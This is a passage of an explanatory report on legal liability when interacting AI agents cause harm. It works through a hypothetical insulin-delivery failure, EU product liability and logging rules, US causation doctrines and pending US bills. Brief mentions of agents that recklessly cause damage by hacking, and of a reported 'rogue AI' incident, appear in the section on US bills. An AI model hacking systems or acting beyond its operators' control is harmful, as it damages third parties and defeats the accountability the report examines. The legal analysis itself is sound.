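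Srinivasan finds the same assumption in California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. The law stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. However, it doesn't settle which company is responsible when three companies' agents interact. Older doctrines are also hard to apply to such cases. The rules on defective components assume that a manufacturer chose the parts, whereas agents may choose one another while they work.

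Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log at every handoff that records the agent's identity, instructions, output and developer. She also wants legislators to state how liability is divided. One of her options is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. That presumption would suit a system in which one agent hands out all the work, but it is harder to apply to the insulin order, where no agent coordinates the whole chain.

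### The draft logging standard

The draft European standard prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), could fill in some of what Article 12 leaves open. It comes from CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's standards bodies. If the Commission cites the final version in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it can presume it complies with the requirements the standard covers.

The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the provider to check that it matched the approved version and stayed within its intended purpose. An agent could pass that check and still have caused harm. But the draft would help investigators by counting an expected change that doesn't happen as an event, so a log could record that the distributor's agent never queried the reduced order. It would also help by requiring firms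 to keep the logs of a dangerous situation that could cause irreversible harm until the harm can be identified and attributed, which could take much longer than six months for a death on the ward.

The draft went out for comment and a vote, a stage known as the enquiry, on 28 May 2026. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's catalogue entry (2026) lists 27 July as the end of the enquiry and 30 May 2027 as the publication date. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows AI standards to skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well, with the comments left for the next edition. The draft also relies on an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still unfinished in June according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that the first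 AI Act standard to receive official status covers quality management.

### When nobody can prove the cause

Someone who sues for compensation normally has to prove that the defendant caused the harm. Courts in England and the US require proof that this is more likely than not, while many other European courts require a higher probability.

This rule can leave a victim without compensation. If the distributor's software didn't save the random draw behind its cancellation, investigators might be able to say only that there was a one-in-three chance that the hospital's cut caused the shortage. A claim based on the cut would then fail completely, but if the chance were 51%, an English court could award full compensation.

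Legal systems sometimes ease the victim's burden of proving causation. BIICL, a research institute for comparative law, studied compensation for industrial pollution and found that the idea was familiar in every country it examined. The reasons for easing the burden included inequality between the parties, evidence the victim couldn't obtain, and scientific uncertainty. All three can arise with AI agents, but the main doctrines come from quite different cases.

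Joint and several liability allows a victim to recover the whole loss from any one responsible party. It usually applies only after the victim has shown that each defendant contributed to the same indivisible harm, or that the defendants acted together, and many US states have restricted it. If the distributor and the carrier each broke a duty, and either breach alone would have been enough to cause the shortage, American courts would generally treat both as causes, much as the NESS test does. A patient could then recover the whole loss from either firm. The rule doesn't help a patient who can't show that a particular firm contributed.

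Alternative liability deals with that problem in a narrow set of cases. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit his eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California held both hunters liable unless one could prove that he hadn't fired the shot. The doctrine generally requires that every defendant acted wrongfully, that one of them caused the harm, and that the victim sues everyone who might have caused it.

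The dispute over the van may fail the first condition, though it looks similar. The carrier had good reason to reassign the van if the cancellation came first, and the distributor may have had good reason to cancel if the reassignment came first. Only one firm would then have acted wrongfully, so a court applying *Summers* couldn't shift the burden to both. The doctrine would fit better if both agents had broken their instructions and only the missing log could show whose breach caused the shortage.

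In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman said she had developed a tumour because her mother took the drug DES during pregnancy. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and she couldn't identify the one that made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue manufacturers that together held a substantial share of the market. Under this rule, known as market-share liability, a company with 10% of sales would owe 10% of the damages unless it could show that it hadn't made those pills.

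Market-share liability works roughly for the pills because they were interchangeable. Over many cases, a company with 10% of sales would pay for about 10% of the harm. Two agents that run on the same model can have different instructions, tools and data, so their market shares are weak evidence of which one caused a particular shortage. The doctrine might suit a faulty tool that several vendors sold in identical form, but many courts have rejected it even for drugs.

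Courts can also draw an adverse inference, assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) governs lost electronic records. It applies if the party had a duty to preserve the record because it was in a lawsuit or expected one, did not take reasonable steps to preserve it, and cannot replace it. To draw an adverse inference, the court must also find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. Without that finding, the court can order only what is needed to make up for the loss.

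This rule would not penalise a carrier that automatically deleted its log after 30 days, before anyone mentioned the insulin. It also would not penalise a firm that never logged its agent's inputs, unless another law required it to. The doctrine deters people from destroying evidence when they expect a lawsuit, but it gives them little reason to create evidence.

### The new Product Liability Directive

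The European Commission proposed the *EU AI Liability Directive* in 2022 on the grounds that AI's opacity and autonomy can make fault and causation excessively difficult to prove. The directive would have allowed courts to presume that a company's fault led to an AI system's output. The victim would still have had to prove that the output led to the harm, which is the difficult part in a chain of agents. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

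That leaves the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to cover older products. The new directive counts software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a distributor that built its own agent could be liable for it.

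Liability is strict, so the victim must prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the law requires or as people are entitled to expect. In deciding this, courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, which could include another firm's agent.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data they don't use for work. A patient harmed by the insulin shortage could claim, but the hospital would have to rely on its contracts to recover the cost of emergency supplies.

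Once a claimant has enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The defendant may also have to compile existing evidence into a new document, such as a readable timeline of what its agent did. It probably wouldn't have to re-run the agent, because that would produce new evidence.

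The directive then allows five presumptions. The last column gives examples of how the distributor might respond:

| What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence | A defect | Other evidence shows that the agent was safe |
| The product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | The rule didn't apply to this agent |
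| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use causes the damage | A defect | The agent worked correctly, and the order it received was wrong |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link | The van had already gone |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link, or both | The logs make proof easy, or point to another cause |

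The second presumption applies when a product lacks logging required by law. A missing log will seldom trigger this presumption, because the AI Act's logging duties are on hold and will later cover only high-risk systems. Even when it does, the court will presume only that the product was defective, and the patient will still need to prove that the defect caused the shortage.

The last presumption is probably the most useful for agent chains. The directive's explanatory text mentions machine learning and the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as reasons why proof might be too difficult. The claimant has to argue that proof is too difficult but doesn't have to prove the difficulty. However, the directive doesn't define "likely", and a one-in-three chance probably isn't enough. The presumption should help most in countries whose courts normally require proof to a high probability.

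The idea has some precedent. According to Mondaq, the EU's top court held in 2015 that a pacemaker could count as defective because devices in its product group failed unusually often. In 2017 it let national courts rely on serious, specific and consistent presumptions in vaccine cases where there was no scientific consensus.

### A patient's claim for the missing insulin

Suppose a patient sues the distributor, which built its own agent. The hospital's records show that the agent cancelled the whole delivery in response to a small reduction in the order. The court finds the claim plausible and orders the distributor to disclose its logs. If the distributor refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

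The patient might then argue that a missed delivery is the typical result of an agent wrongly cancelling orders, so the court should presume the causal link as well. The distributor could answer that the van had already gone, but it would now need evidence, which might exist only in the carrier's log. With that entry missing, the distributor's defence could fail, whereas under the ordinary burden of proof the patient's claim could have failed instead. The presumption therefore gives the distributor a good reason to require signed receipts from its carriers.

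The directive doesn't make the carrier hand over its log if the patient hasn't sued the carrier, because national law governs disclosure by third parties. The directive also covers only evidence the defendant still has. If the distributor deleted its log on schedule, the patient would probably have to rely on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove. The patient has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. A log the distributor kept for only six months could be gone long before the three years are up. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, even if nobody has traced the agent.

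If the carrier's agent was also defective and caused the same injury, both firms could be jointly and severally liable. The distributor couldn't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that an outsider's action contributed to the injury. After paying, it could seek a share of the compensation from other liable firms under national law.

The patient would sue under national law, since a directive instructs governments to change their own laws, in this case by 9 December 2026. If a government misses the deadline, the patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Countries cannot offer more or less protection than the directive does, with a few exceptions, such as holding manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. National law also determines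 how specific a request for evidence must be.

### US bills and contract terms

The US has no federal law specifically on liability for AI agents, as Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains. Under the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it, so a firm can't blame its software as if it were a disobedient employee. This rule links each agent to a firm but doesn't show which agent caused the harm. Keith's *Panel* (2026) reports that Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, noted on a panel in October that negligence claims still require a causal connection.

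On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend the federal computer-crime law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. It would also make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

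The bill responds to cases like the Hugging Face intrusion but wouldn't cover the insulin shortage, which involved no hacking. Prosecutors would still have to show which agent did the damage. At a hearing the day before the announcement, Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same liability as other manufacturers. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that the White House and industry preferred voluntary commitments. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about incidents, which would help tracing more than a liability rule alone.

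Other bills address different parts of the problem. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would have NIST find or develop standards for delegating consent and for auditing agents' identities and actions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It leaves open who pays if an agent misreads an instruction and, for instance, books a much more expensive hotel than its user expected. The bill concerns consumers' agents on large online platforms, so it would do little for a hospital and its suppliers. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft to make it easier to sue AI developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

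Contracts can instead shift the loss to the customer. Dickinson Wright reports that one major AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If the distributor had accepted such terms, it might have to bear the loss even if it could prove that the model was at fault. Tracing the model's part in the harm would then do little to help the distributor in a dispute with the vendor.

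These terms bind only the parties that agreed to them, so they don't stop a patient from suing. The EU directive also bars manufacturers from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract. But it lets a manufacturer agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software company for a defective component. In the US, the AI LEAD Act would restrict unconscionably one-sided waivers, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*.

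### Could strict liability make tracing unnecessary?

If the law made all four firms in the insulin case jointly and strictly liable for any injury their chain caused, the patient would be paid without needing to know whether the van left before the cancellation, even if the cause could never be recovered. The firms could insure themselves, and nobody would have to spend months re-running agents over a claim that might be worth less than the investigation cost. Keith's panel discussed a related idea, mandatory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on compensation for nuclear accidents.

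This is a strong argument for compensation, but the patient would still have to find the firms. If the forecast came from an impostor, joint liability would not help against the impostor until someone discovered who ran it. The law would also have to define which firms belong to the chain, and it isn't obvious whether a freight exchange does because the distributor's agent read its prices.

The argument over causes might also move from the patient's lawsuit to a later one between the firms. If the distributor paid €90,000, it would want the others to contribute. A court without good evidence might divide the loss equally, at €22,500 each, and any firm whose records showed it played no part would object. Firms can avoid this dispute by agreeing on shares in advance, but only if they have contracts with each other.

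Splitting losses equally can also discourage prevention. Suppose the carrier could spend €10,000 a year on a check that would prevent €30,000 of losses. If all four firms split every loss equally, the carrier would save only €7,500, so the check wouldn't pay for itself. If investigators could trace those losses to the carrier and it had to bear them, it would save the full €30,000.

Firms can, however, learn to prevent harms without explaining every one. They can test their agents in simulations or compare many incidents, as the study of German petrol stations did with prices. Strict liability may encourage such work, since a firm that expects to pay has a reason to look for the problem. But the firm has to know roughly where to look, because improving the carrier's agent won't help if bad forecasts cause the shortages.

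People also disagree about whether joint liability is fair. A careful hospital might have to pay the other firms' shares if they went bankrupt. Joint liability can be defended here because the hospital chose to use agents and the patient didn't, but that argument is harder to make for a small haulage company that couldn't inspect the forecast. Criminal punishment needs stronger grounds. A prosecutor using the AI Agent Accountability Act would have to connect the damage to a particular operator's agent, even if the victims had already been paid.
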